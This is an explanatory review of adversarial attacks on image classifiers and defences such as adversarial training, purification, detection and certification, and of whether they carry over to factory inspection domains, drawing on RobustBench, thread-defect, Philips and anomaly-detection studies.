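# Do defences against adversarial images carry over between image domains, and what does adversarial training cost?

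## Adversarial images, the main defences and three ways to reuse them

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a computer vision model misreads it. The alteration, called a perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. An optimisation algorithm works out which pixels to brighten and which to darken to push the model towards a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey of the field by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), found neither an efficient remedy nor a fully accepted explanation of why such images exist.

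Suppose a camera on a production line photographs a metal housing with a scratch across one face. A classifier labels the image "scratched", and the housing goes to the reject bin. Now suppose someone intercepts the image before it reaches the classifier and shifts each pixel by a few brightness levels out of 255. An inspector comparing the two images would see the same scratch in both, but the classifier labels the altered one "good", perhaps with high confidence, and the housing ships.

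Researchers have proposed many defences, usually developing and testing each one on a single image domain. A domain is a kind of image with its own subject matter, camera, lighting and labels, such as steel surfaces or tissue slides. When a defence works on its source domain, people with a different target domain want to use it too. They need to know whether it will still work there and how much computation it will take.

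### What the attacker may change

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the system. Machado and colleagues also include the attacker's goal. In the factory, the attacker might only want to change "scratched" to "good", whereas most published tests count any wrong label as a successful attack. The strictest common setting is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model completely.

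The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), caps how much an attacker may change an image. Most work measures the change with the L∞ norm, the largest difference at any single pixel between the original and the altered image. Every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Under the L2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean distance between the two images instead, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Stickers and printed patches need their own threat models. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these attacks at length.

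*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of web photographs. Both thresholds come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every image of that kind within the budget. Whether it does depends on the kind of picture. A dog in a photograph is still recognisable after a shift of 8 levels. But a dark hairline scratch that differs from the metal around it by 12 levels may disappear, because an attacker can close a gap of 16 by brightening the scratch by 8 and darkening the metal by 8. The altered image then shows no scratch, so a model that calls it "good" is correct. Even the budget therefore needs a check before it is applied to images of factory parts instead of photographs like these.

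Clean accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, an undefended network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

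### The PGD attack and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack on which most of this work rests. It changes the image in small steps, each of which follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The attack starts from the original image $x$ or from a random point within the budget around it. The model is $f_\theta$, with weights θ, and $y$ is the correct label, "scratched" in the example. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether more brightness would raise or lower the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus. The step size is α. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the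 valid brightness range.

In the earlier example, the pixel has brightness 120. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, if the gradient is positive at every step, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection then keeps it at 128. The number after the attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes one.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a teaching tool. Madry and colleagues set out its objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018:

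$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the model's loss under the worst perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. The outer minimum is over the weights θ, and it makes this worst-case loss as low as possible on average (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$) over images and labels from the training distribution $D$. No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so the trainer approximates the solution with PGD. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. Each batch needs new attacks because the weights keep changing, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

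The objective averages only over $D$. If $D$ contains photographs, the objective does not constrain how the model behaves on images of steel surfaces. Some robustness may still carry over, but the formula gives no reason to expect it, so experiments have to test it. The objective also does not cover a larger ε or a different norm.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. The RobustBench software library's tables on PyPI (the Python package index), dated May 2026, include two versions of ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, on ImageNet. The ordinary version has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, which is accuracy on attacked images, at ε = 4/255. An adversarially trained version from 2020 has 34.96% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 12.5 points lower, at 64.02%.

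### Filters, detectors and certificates

Purification processes the image before classification to remove any adversarial perturbation, so the classifier needs no retraining. The simplest tools are filters, such as a blur, a compression step, or an autoencoder (a network that squeezes an image into a compact code and rebuilds it). More elaborate systems redraw the image with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in stages. Filters are easy to add, but one tuned on photographs may erase a defect such as a hairline scratch along with the attack, because both are fine detail.

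Detection aims to identify tampered images so that the system can refuse them or send the part to a person. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list several detector networks, some of which read the internal states of the classifier. Another, ADNet, is a separate module that is not tied to a specific model. This makes it easy to attach to other systems, but its criteria for a normal image may not fit a new domain. A detector may raise frequent false alarms on untampered images of an unfamiliar kind.

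Certified methods prove that a network is robust instead of testing it with attacks. One approach carries the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and checks that no combination can change the answer. Another classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and derives a guarantee from the vote. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues say is often far too low, especially for networks trained without certification. The bound can be tight, but achieving this can reduce clean accuracy. A small certified network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

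These families protect against different things, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism defends against all attacks. This is one reason to use hybrid defences, which combine methods of different kinds.

### Why the choice of attack decides the result

A static evaluation tests a defence on adversarial images made against the undefended model. With a filter in front of it, the scratch classifier will correctly classify many of the images that fooled it before. This shows that the filter disrupts those particular perturbations, but the evaluation does not test an attacker who knows about the filter and targets the filter and classifier together.

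Defensive distillation is the classic example of a defence that hid a network's weaknesses without removing them. It trains the network in a way that flattens its response to small changes. In the original experiments, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount them, it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. It also shrank the gradients that the attacks relied on by a factor of $10^{30}$, which made them too small to follow. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence by taking their gradients from the network's raw scores, before the final step that turns those scores into probabilities.

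An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system. If a step in the defence, such as rounding the pixel values, gives no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages over many draws. If the defence includes a detector, the attacker adds the detector's output to the loss and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. An adaptive attack can still miss weaknesses. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke several defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

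The same group responded to unreliable testing with a standard test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. None needs tuning by hand, which removes one easy way to make a defence look good. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to submitted models and also records any lower score from further attacks.

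Recent papers still treat the pair as the standard. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls AutoAttack the standard benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says it is widely considered the most reliable one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drew its extra ImageNet models from the leaderboard. It discarded seven of the 24 highest-ranked because they were models it already used, or smaller variants or descendants of those models, so the top of the leaderboard has fewer independent successes than entries.

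On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255. It dates from 2024 and was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original data. The 2018 model of Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% in the same table. For ImageNet, the top model in the library's May 2026 tables was MIMIR Swin-L, a large transformer network with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. Those tables may understate the best robust accuracy achieved so far, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model that they do not list.

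Testing with AutoAttack alone can still overstate a defence's robustness. The clearest cases on the leaderboard are components added to networks that were already adversarially trained, such as MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The table compares networks with and without such components, using the CIFAR-10 figures above and RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-100, a related image collection with a hundred classes.

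| Added component | Data | Robust accuracy of the base network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

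Every component seems to help under AutoAttack, but under the strongest attack on record each modified network scores slightly below its base network. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was PGD with a smooth approximation of the new component. For the neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation, the evaluators added attack images made against the base network, and these fooled the modified network in cases where the direct attack had failed. Reusing such images can therefore be a useful extra test, but it is never sufficient by itself.

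RobustBench accepts only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at the moment of use, because other designs can defeat standard attacks without becoming more robust. Many filters and purifiers fall outside these rules, and each needs an adaptive attack designed for it. RobustBench's three image collections all consist of everyday photographs, so a high rank is good evidence of robustness on such photographs, but not necessarily on factory or hospital images.

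### Reusing a defence in another domain

There are three ways to carry a defence over, and they call for different evidence.

A defence can be reused unchanged only if its output makes sense in the target domain. A classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 labels has no label for a scratch, but a filter, a detector or a model that accepts its labels as words can at least run. Testing whether the defence still works requires new attacks, generated on target images against the complete, frozen system. For a detector, the test should also measure the rate of false alarms on clean target images.

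To reuse weights, an engineer fine-tunes the trained network, which means continuing its training on target images. The pretrained network then serves as a backbone, a source of features for the new task. If the further training is also adversarial, the procedure is called robust fine-tuning. In their 2023 work on adversarial training for ImageNet, Singh, Croce and Hein used robust ImageNet weights to initialise robust segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of the whole image. Testing whether the old weights contribute to robust accuracy requires giving an ordinary backbone the same training on the same target images, because the new training alone may account for the result.

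Reusing the method means keeping only the procedure and repeating it on new data. For example, a 2023 recipe listed in RobustBench trains the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 million synthetic images for each. It reaches 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 75.22% and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. The lower clean accuracy shows that CIFAR-100 is a harder task, but this explains only part of the fall in robust accuracy. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, about 76% remain correct under attack on CIFAR-10 and about 57% on CIFAR-100. Both collections consist of tiny photographs, so the fall occurred without a large change of domain. The result supports reusing the recipe, but it doesn't show whether the network trained on CIFAR-10 would resist attacks on CIFAR-100, and each repetition requires a new training run.

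In the literature, "transferability" usually refers to attacks, not to any of these kinds of reuse. An adversarial image made for one model often works against another, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe, which lets an attacker succeed without access to the target model. This transfer is between models and can happen within a single image domain.

Ordinary accuracy under domain shift is also distinct from robustness to attack. A new camera or different lighting can lower a model's accuracy with no attacker present, and a model that copes well with such changes may have no resistance to an attack. According to the library's tables, the undefended CIFAR-10 network that scores zero under attack still classifies 73.46% of images correctly under common corruptions such as blur and noise. Robust accuracy may also fall in a new domain because the model no longer recognises the clean images,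 which readers can check only if a study reports both clean and robust accuracy.

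## Factory inspection systems with defences fitted to them

Factory images are a hard test for defences developed on photographs, because the defects are faint and good parts look much alike. Two research groups have fitted defences to inspection systems. One group inspects screw threads and guards against an attack that uses transparent image files. The other worked with a Philips factory and compared general-purpose filters with retraining.

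### A screw-thread inspector and the transparency channel

*An Integrated and Robust Vision System for Internal and External Thread Defect* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that photographs threaded parts inside and out. A fisheye lens with a ring of LEDs covers the inner wall, and a high-definition camera covers the outside. Software sharpens and brightens the images. Real defects are scarce, so a diffusion model generates extra examples for training. SLF-YOLO, a network from the YOLO family of fast object detectors, then draws boxes around scratches, breaks and corrosion. To protect the network, the group added the Histogram–MSE Defense Model, which checks images for attacks that use the transparency channel.

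An ordinary colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Some formats, PNG among them, can store a fourth number, alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A program that displays the file blends each pixel with whatever lies behind it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), a study of transparency attacks on video, gives the rule:

$$P = \alpha \, C_{RGB} + (1-\alpha)\, C_{BG}$$

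Here $C_{RGB}$ is the stored colour, $C_{BG}$ is the background colour and $P$ is the colour on the screen. Alpha runs from 0 for a transparent pixel to 1 for an opaque one. Suppose a pixel has a stored brightness of 60 out of 255 and an alpha of 0.3, and the background is white. The screen shows 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 255 ≈ 197, a light grey. Software that drops the alpha channel passes the stored 60 to the network, so the network gets a different picture from the one a person sees.

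The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2024) reports that vision models frequently overlook the alpha channel, which sets transparency. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025), a paper from the same university, turns this oversight into an attack. The attacker stores the picture meant for the network in the three colour channels and chooses alpha so that a person sees a different picture. On a white background, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a pixel with stored brightness $c$ appears to have brightness $p$ when alpha is $(1-p)/(1-c)$. This works wherever the stored picture is no brighter than the visible one. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2024) likewise adjusts the darkness of the hidden picture to suit the transparency. In a factory, the colour channels could hold a darkened picture of a sound thread, while an engineer who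 opened the file would see the cracked one. The attacker needs neither access to the model nor trial queries to it.

Fu and colleagues also define a different kind of attack, which optimises a perturbation δ against the detector and blends it into the image $x$ as $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\delta$. They typically keep both α and the largest value of δ below 0.1.

They measured how much SLF-YOLO was harmed by an alpha attack and by two visible attacks, one that shifts the balance of the colour channels and one that places high-contrast patches over important regions such as thread edges. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that mark a real defect, and recall is the share of real defects that it finds. Mean average precision, or mAP, combines the two over all confidence levels. In mAP@0.5, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the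 two boxes cover. mAP@0.5–0.95 averages the results for this threshold and stricter ones.

| Attack on SLF-YOLO | Precision | Recall | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.5–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.521 |
| Alpha channel | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Colour shift | 0.732 | 0.373 | 0.515 | 0.340 |
| Patches | 0.754 | 0.840 | 0.764 | 0.511 |

Under the alpha attack, fewer than 2% of the boxes mark a real defect. The patches have a milder effect, adding false boxes while recall rises slightly. The size of the alpha effect is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper also reports a second test with the same attacked figures but much better results on clean images, including a recall of 0.958. Depending on which clean result is used, the attack lowers recall by either 67 or 83 points. Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

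All these figures are for the detector without its defence. The paper has no corresponding figures with the defence switched on, so its claim of "strong resilience against alpha channel attacks" rests on how the defence works and on one example.

### How the Histogram–MSE model decides

The defence builds two greyscale pictures from each file. The first averages the three colour channels and ignores alpha, as a network's input software might. The second blends the file over white, as a web page might. The defence then measures the pictures' histogram overlap, which is how similar their distributions of brightness are, regardless of where each brightness occurs. It also calculates the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels. An overlap below 0.05 or an MSE above 0.01 raises an alarm. The check takes less than 20 milliseconds on a standard processor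 and uses no neural network.

In Fu and colleagues' worked example, the overlap is 0.0015 and the MSE is 0.2054, so the file fails both tests by a wide margin. They say that such thresholds flag attacks reliably, but they don't report detection or false-alarm rates over a set of files.

The example also differs greatly from the attack they define. With α and δ below 0.1, no pixel can change by much more than a tenth of the brightness range, so the MSE between the original and altered images can hardly exceed 0.01, which is the alarm threshold. The example's MSE of 0.2054 corresponds to a typical difference of about 45% of the range. That fits a file with a second picture hidden in it, as in *AlphaDog*, rather than a faint blended perturbation. The thresholds are suited to detecting a hidden picture and would miss most attacks within the stated limits.

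For a grey pixel with stored brightness $C$ and opacity $\alpha$, the two pictures differ by $(1-\alpha)(1-C)$. If the pixel is opaque, $\alpha$ is 1 and the difference is zero, whatever the brightness. A PGD attack, a patch or a colour shift in an opaque image therefore changes both pictures identically. The MSE stays at zero and the histograms match, so the test cannot detect the change.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless call the framework "inherently adaptable to other types of adversarial perturbations". They suggest frequency analysis for fine noise, local comparisons for patches and colour histograms for colour shifts, but they tried none of these and list them as future work. Extending the framework is harder than this suggests, because the alpha test can compare two pictures from one transparent file and the other tests cannot. A patched photograph supplies only one picture, and the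 inspection system has no clean copy to compare it with. A patch test would therefore need some model of how a normal thread looks. Anomaly detectors learn such models, but separately for each product.

### Would discarding the transparency channel be enough?

Whether removing the alpha channel helps depends on what the software already does with it, and Fu and colleagues describe two incompatible cases. In their introduction, they say that most industrial detectors accept four-channel images without removing alpha. If so, the attacker's values in the fourth channel reach the network, and removing the channel keeps them out. They recommend this removal twice. Their account of the defence, however, assumes that the model already discards alpha. In that case, the attack exploits the removal, because the network receives the attacker's stored colours while a person sees the blended picture.

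A simple remedy that also covers the second case is to blend the file over a fixed background first and send the result to both the network and the screen. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) reports that many vision algorithms either ignore the alpha layer or flatten it, and flattening protects the system only if the background matches the one the person sees. Since inspection images don't need transparent pixels, a factory can more simply refuse any file that contains a pixel with an alpha below 1, or save its images in a format without alpha, such as JPEG.

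These remedies depend on the file format, not the image domain. A rule that rejects transparent pixels works the same way for threads, tissue slides and web photographs, and needs no tuning. The thresholds of the Histogram–MSE model transfer less well. Because the difference contains the factor $(1-C)$, a bright image such as a tissue slide gives a smaller error than dark metal for the same alpha values. Legitimate web graphics with transparent backgrounds could also set off the alarm. The defence therefore needs little work to move to another domain, but it protects only against attacks that use transparency. Anyone who can alter the file can still attack the colours of an opaque image.

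Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the defence mainly against alpha attacks and that physical and adaptive attacks remain little studied. They expect the inspector to do worse on very complex surfaces and very poor images, and they warn that relying heavily on synthetic defects may bias it. They have yet to test it on production lines or on data from several factories.

### Two products from one Philips factory

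The Philips work is older but more informative about transfer, because it applied the same defences to two products. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) used images from the company's plant in Drachten, the Netherlands. At the logo station, a camera photographs each product after printing, and a small convolutional network decides whether the product continues down the line or is discarded. The researchers assumed that the attacker had broken into the camera or the servers.

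The first dataset has 592 images of a decorative shaver part: 203 show normal parts, 198 show flow lines and 191 show marks. The second has 3,564 images of printed logos, with 2,700 normal prints, 244 double prints and 620 interrupted ones. Because most of the logos are normal, a classifier that labelled every logo normal would be 76% accurate but miss every misprint. Labelling every shaver part normal would give an accuracy of only 34%.

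The team ran ten attacks from the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They include PGD, the fast gradient method, two attacks by Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool and NewtonFool (both of which look for small changes that alter the answer), the gradient-free Square Attack, and one that shifts and rotates the image. PGD took ten steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 76 brightness levels out of 255, more than nine times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Changes that large could completely hide a faint flow line.

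The first line of defence was four filters, each with the same setting for both products, so the study tests whether they work on both without retuning. JPEG compression at quality 50 discards fine detail, and spatial smoothing evens out each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 window. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the image from a random sample of its pixels and favours smooth surfaces. Feature squeezing rounds brightness to fewer levels, but the study used 8 bits, which keeps all 256 levels of an ordinary greyscale image. At that setting it can undo only changes smaller than half a level, so the results are little evidence of how well feature squeezing works in general.

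Anastasiou and colleagues tested a two-way task, with the labels "usual" and "malicious", and a three-way task of naming the defect. They mostly rank the results without giving exact differences. In the two-way task, the gradient-based attacks cut accuracy heavily on the shaver parts but only slightly on the logos. Spatial smoothing and total variation minimisation recovered equal amounts of accuracy on the shaver parts against five of the ten attacks, while total variation minimisation was the best filter on the logos. In the three-way task, total variation minimisation was slightly better on the shaver parts, but on the logos it was less effective against six of the attacks, including DeepFool and the fast gradient method. A filter chosen for one product or task therefore could not be assumed to suit the other.

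The study cannot show why the products differed, because far more than the subject of the images changed. The logo network had more than four times as much data, twice as many filters and a different training schedule. The team also prepared the images differently. It extracted the directions of edges for the shaver parts and, for the logos, applied a threshold that separates dark from light. All the attacks altered the images after this step. A real attacker who controlled the camera would have to get a perturbation through the threshold, which might be harder.

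### Retraining and the discriminator

Retraining with attacked images did better on average than any of the filters, and Anastasiou and colleagues recommend it for anyone who wants a single defence for every case. They call it adversarial training, but their procedure was weaker than the one Madry and colleagues defined. They generated attacked images against the original network, added them to the training data with their correct labels, and trained a second network on the mixture. A network trained this way may still fail against attacks computed for its own weights.

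The team also built a discriminator, a classifier that identifies both the product's condition and whether someone has attacked the image. The shaver parts have three conditions (normal, flow lines and marks), each with one label for untouched images and another for attacked ones, making six labels in total. The discriminator did well on images attacked with PGD. But each experiment used the same attack algorithm for training and testing, so the discriminator may have learned the traces of that algorithm rather than general signs of tampering. Because its labels are specific to one product, another factory could reuse the method but not the trained model.

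In all of these tests, the attacker had full access to the original network but did not adapt the attacks to the filter, the retraining or the discriminator. Accuracy against adaptive attacks could therefore be far lower than the study's reported recovery suggests. The comparison between products is still informative, because the filters ranked differently from one product to the next even against unadapted attacks.

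### A third product: soothers

The Philips study was part of STAR, a European Union research project on AI in manufacturing. In a later account from the project, *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) give figures for a third product, the upper part of a baby's soother, where a missed defect could harm a child. They call it the most challenging of the project's test beds. The test used the same toolbox, with four attacks, the same four kinds of filter, and adversarial training.

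The classifiers were 93% to 98% accurate without an attack. DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and PGD each cut accuracy to below 30%, while NewtonFool cut it only to 84%. Feature squeezing, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing all restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool. Total variation minimisation failed against DeepFool, although it was the best filter for the logos in the two-way task. All four filters failed against PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Only adversarial training worked against all the attacks, and Rožanec and colleagues conclude that there is no clear mapping between attacks and defences.

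DeepFool and PGD probably differ here because of how the attacks work. DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two labels, so the attacked image lies just beyond it and a slight blur can push it back. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its steps and budget allow, which usually carries the image well past the boundary. If so, the recovery to 98% is mostly due to how little DeepFool changes the image, and an attacker who expected a filter could push the image further past the boundary.

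Across the three products, repeating the retraining procedure on each product's own images was the most dependable defence, while a filter with fixed settings was unreliable. This evidence is limited, because all three products come from one company and no one in the project tested whether a network hardened on shaver parts resists attacks on soothers. Rožanec and colleagues note a more basic obstacle to such a test: developers build inspection systems for particular products. Building one system that can inspect many products remains an open problem, even without an attacker.

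### Attack realism and deployment in industrial research

The same weaknesses appear in a much larger set of studies. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 50 studies of machine learning in connected industrial equipment. Most use sensor readings or network traffic and few use images, so the review is better evidence of how researchers test defences than of how well image defences work.

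Of the 28 studies that present attacks, half assume only a white-box attacker. Another 21% assume only a black-box attacker, who can at most observe the system's responses, and 18% assume partial knowledge. Only one study compares white-box and black-box attacks on the same target. Alsaidlani and colleagues argue that attackers seldom have a deployed model's gradients, and they treat white-box results as an upper bound on the danger. But the severity of a white-box test makes it useful for judging a defence, provided that the attacker also knows the defence. Most studies in the review use fixed attacks that do not respond to the defender. Such tests can exaggerate the threat to an undefended factory and also make a defence look stronger than it is, as in the Philips study, where the attacker knew every weight of the network but nothing about the filter in front of it.

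The review found no study that tested one attack or defence across several industrial domains under a consistent protocol. The closest case with images compares an industrial dataset, Conveyor-V3, with CIFAR-10. The defence adds a front end to ResNet-50, modelled on the first stage of visual processing in the brain. On the conveyor images, twenty-step PGD at a budget of 0.01 reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0%, while the modified network kept about 50%. On CIFAR-10, under five-step PGD, the gain was only about 5 to 9 points at budgets between 0.05 and 0.15. The defence helped on both datasets, which Alsaidlani and colleagues take as a sign that the design generalises beyond industrial images, but the attacks and budgets differed too much to show how the size of the gain depends on the image domain.

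There is even less evidence on deployment. In their review, Alsaidlani and colleagues describe a nearly inverse relation between reported robustness and ease of use. Detectors and layered defences have the strongest reported results but need the most computation. Adversarial training is the easiest to run on small devices once training is over, but its gains are moderate and depend on the attack. Some studies report training time or communication overhead, but none measures a defence on a specific class of edge hardware, the small computers beside the machines. Only one gives a physical timing, an update time of 0.093 seconds in an experiment with a motor. Alsaidlani and colleagues therefore propose that future studies report attack success with and without access to the model, the loss of accuracy at a stated budget, and the computing overhead on a representative edge device.

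## Anomaly detectors made robust product by product

The Philips team trained its classifiers on example images of every defect. Many production lines can't supply enough such images, because sound parts far outnumber faulty ones and a new fault may look unlike any earlier one. Inspection systems therefore often use anomaly detection. The model trains only on images of normal parts and gives each new image an anomaly score, which is higher the more the image differs from the normal ones. The system rejects any part whose score exceeds a threshold.

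The usual benchmark is MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 factory images in 15 categories. *Multi-AD* (2026) lists the categories as five textures, such as carpet and grid, and ten objects, such as screws and pills, with 73 types of defect in total. *Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Loss for Robust Feature Representations* (2023) gives the split as 3,629 training images and 1,725 test images. Defects appear only in the test images.

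### Measuring and attacking an anomaly score

Accuracy depends on where the engineer sets the threshold, so researchers compare detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose a test set has three damaged screws and four sound ones, which makes 12 pairs. If the damaged screw scores higher in 11 of them, the AUC is 11/12, or about 92%. A detector that guesses gets about 50%, and one that ranks every pair wrong gets 0%. Clean AUC is measured on unaltered images, and robust AUC is measured after an attack.

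PGD works on a detector as it does on a classifier, except that it follows the gradient of the anomaly score instead of the loss, raising the score of normal parts and lowering the score of defective ones. The published tests attack both kinds of image. An attacker who only wants faulty parts to ship needs to alter only the images of defective parts, so robust AUC measures performance under more tampering than that attacker would need.

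Undefended detectors have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked five of them on the toothbrush category of MVTec AD. The detectors' AUC ranged from 85.3% to 100% on clean images. With ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, all five fell to 0%, meaning every defective toothbrush received a lower anomaly score than every sound one.

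### Adversarial training without defective examples

Because the training images show only normal parts, adversarial training can teach the detector to resist attacks that cause false alarms, but not attacks that hide a scratch. Attacks of the second kind let faulty parts through.

Cao and colleagues tried this one-sided training on two existing detectors, using BTAD, a dataset of three industrial products. At ε = 2/255, the average robust AUC of one detector, FastFlow, fell from 11.7% to 4.9%. That of the other, CFA, rose from 15.2% to 26.4%, still far below chance. CFA's clean AUC fell from 94.3% to 88.4%.

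They also put a diffusion purifier, designed to clean images for classifiers, in front of CFA. On MVTec AD, the purifier's best setting gave an average robust AUC of 53.2% but cut clean AUC from 99.2% to 78.7%. The purifier erased the defects along with the perturbation, and weaker settings left more of both.

### AdvRAD redraws the part and measures the difference

AdvRAD, the detector that Cao and colleagues built in response, makes use of this erasure. It trains a diffusion model on normal images of a product. To inspect a part, it adds random noise to the image, asks the model to estimate that noise, and subtracts the estimate:

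$$x_k=\sqrt{a_k}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-a_k}\;\eta, \qquad \tilde{x}=\frac{x_k-\sqrt{1-a_k}\;\eta_\theta(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{a_k}}$$

The test image is $x_0$, the noise is $\eta$ and the network's estimate of the noise is $\eta_\theta$. The number $a_k$ shrinks as the noise level $k$ rises, and AdvRAD uses level 100 out of 1,000. If the estimate were perfect, the reconstruction $\tilde{x}$ would equal $x_0$, and for a normal part the two are close. The network has learned only what undamaged surfaces look like, so when a part is scratched, it removes the scratch along with the noise and produces an image of an intact surface.

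AdvRAD then compares the image with its reconstruction at four resolutions. It averages the squared differences, subtracts the error typical of normal training images, and takes the largest remaining deviation as the anomaly score. A scratch that is missing from the reconstruction produces a large difference. A perturbation of two brightness levels is much smaller than the added noise, so it has little effect on the reconstruction. The perturbation remains in the original image, but it adds little to the difference. AdvRAD therefore does not need to distinguish defects from attacks, which the purifier failed to do.

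PGD at ε = 2/255 lowered the average AUC from 93.9% on clean images to 81.1% on MVTec AD, from 96.3% to 81.3% on VisA (12 kinds of object, including circuit boards and food) and from 93.2% to 87.8% on BTAD. Cao and colleagues tested only industrial images.

### From grid to cable: one method, very different scores

The MVTec AD average covers a wide spread. These are six of the 15 categories:

| Category | Clean AUC | Robust AUC | Loss in points |
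|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Zipper | 99.7 | 96.2 | 3.5 |
| Carpet | 73.8 | 70.5 | 3.3 |
| Capsule | 90.5 | 53.5 | 37.0 |
| Pill | 94.4 | 39.0 | 55.4 |
| Cable | 79.2 | 38.9 | 40.3 |

On attacked images, AdvRAD ranks a defective grid above a sound one in 99.6% of pairs, but a defective carpet above a sound one in only 70.5%. The attack lowered neither score much, and AdvRAD is weak on carpet even without it. Pill is more worrying for a factory, which could not tell from the score of 94.4% on clean images that the detector would rank most pairs the wrong way round under attack.

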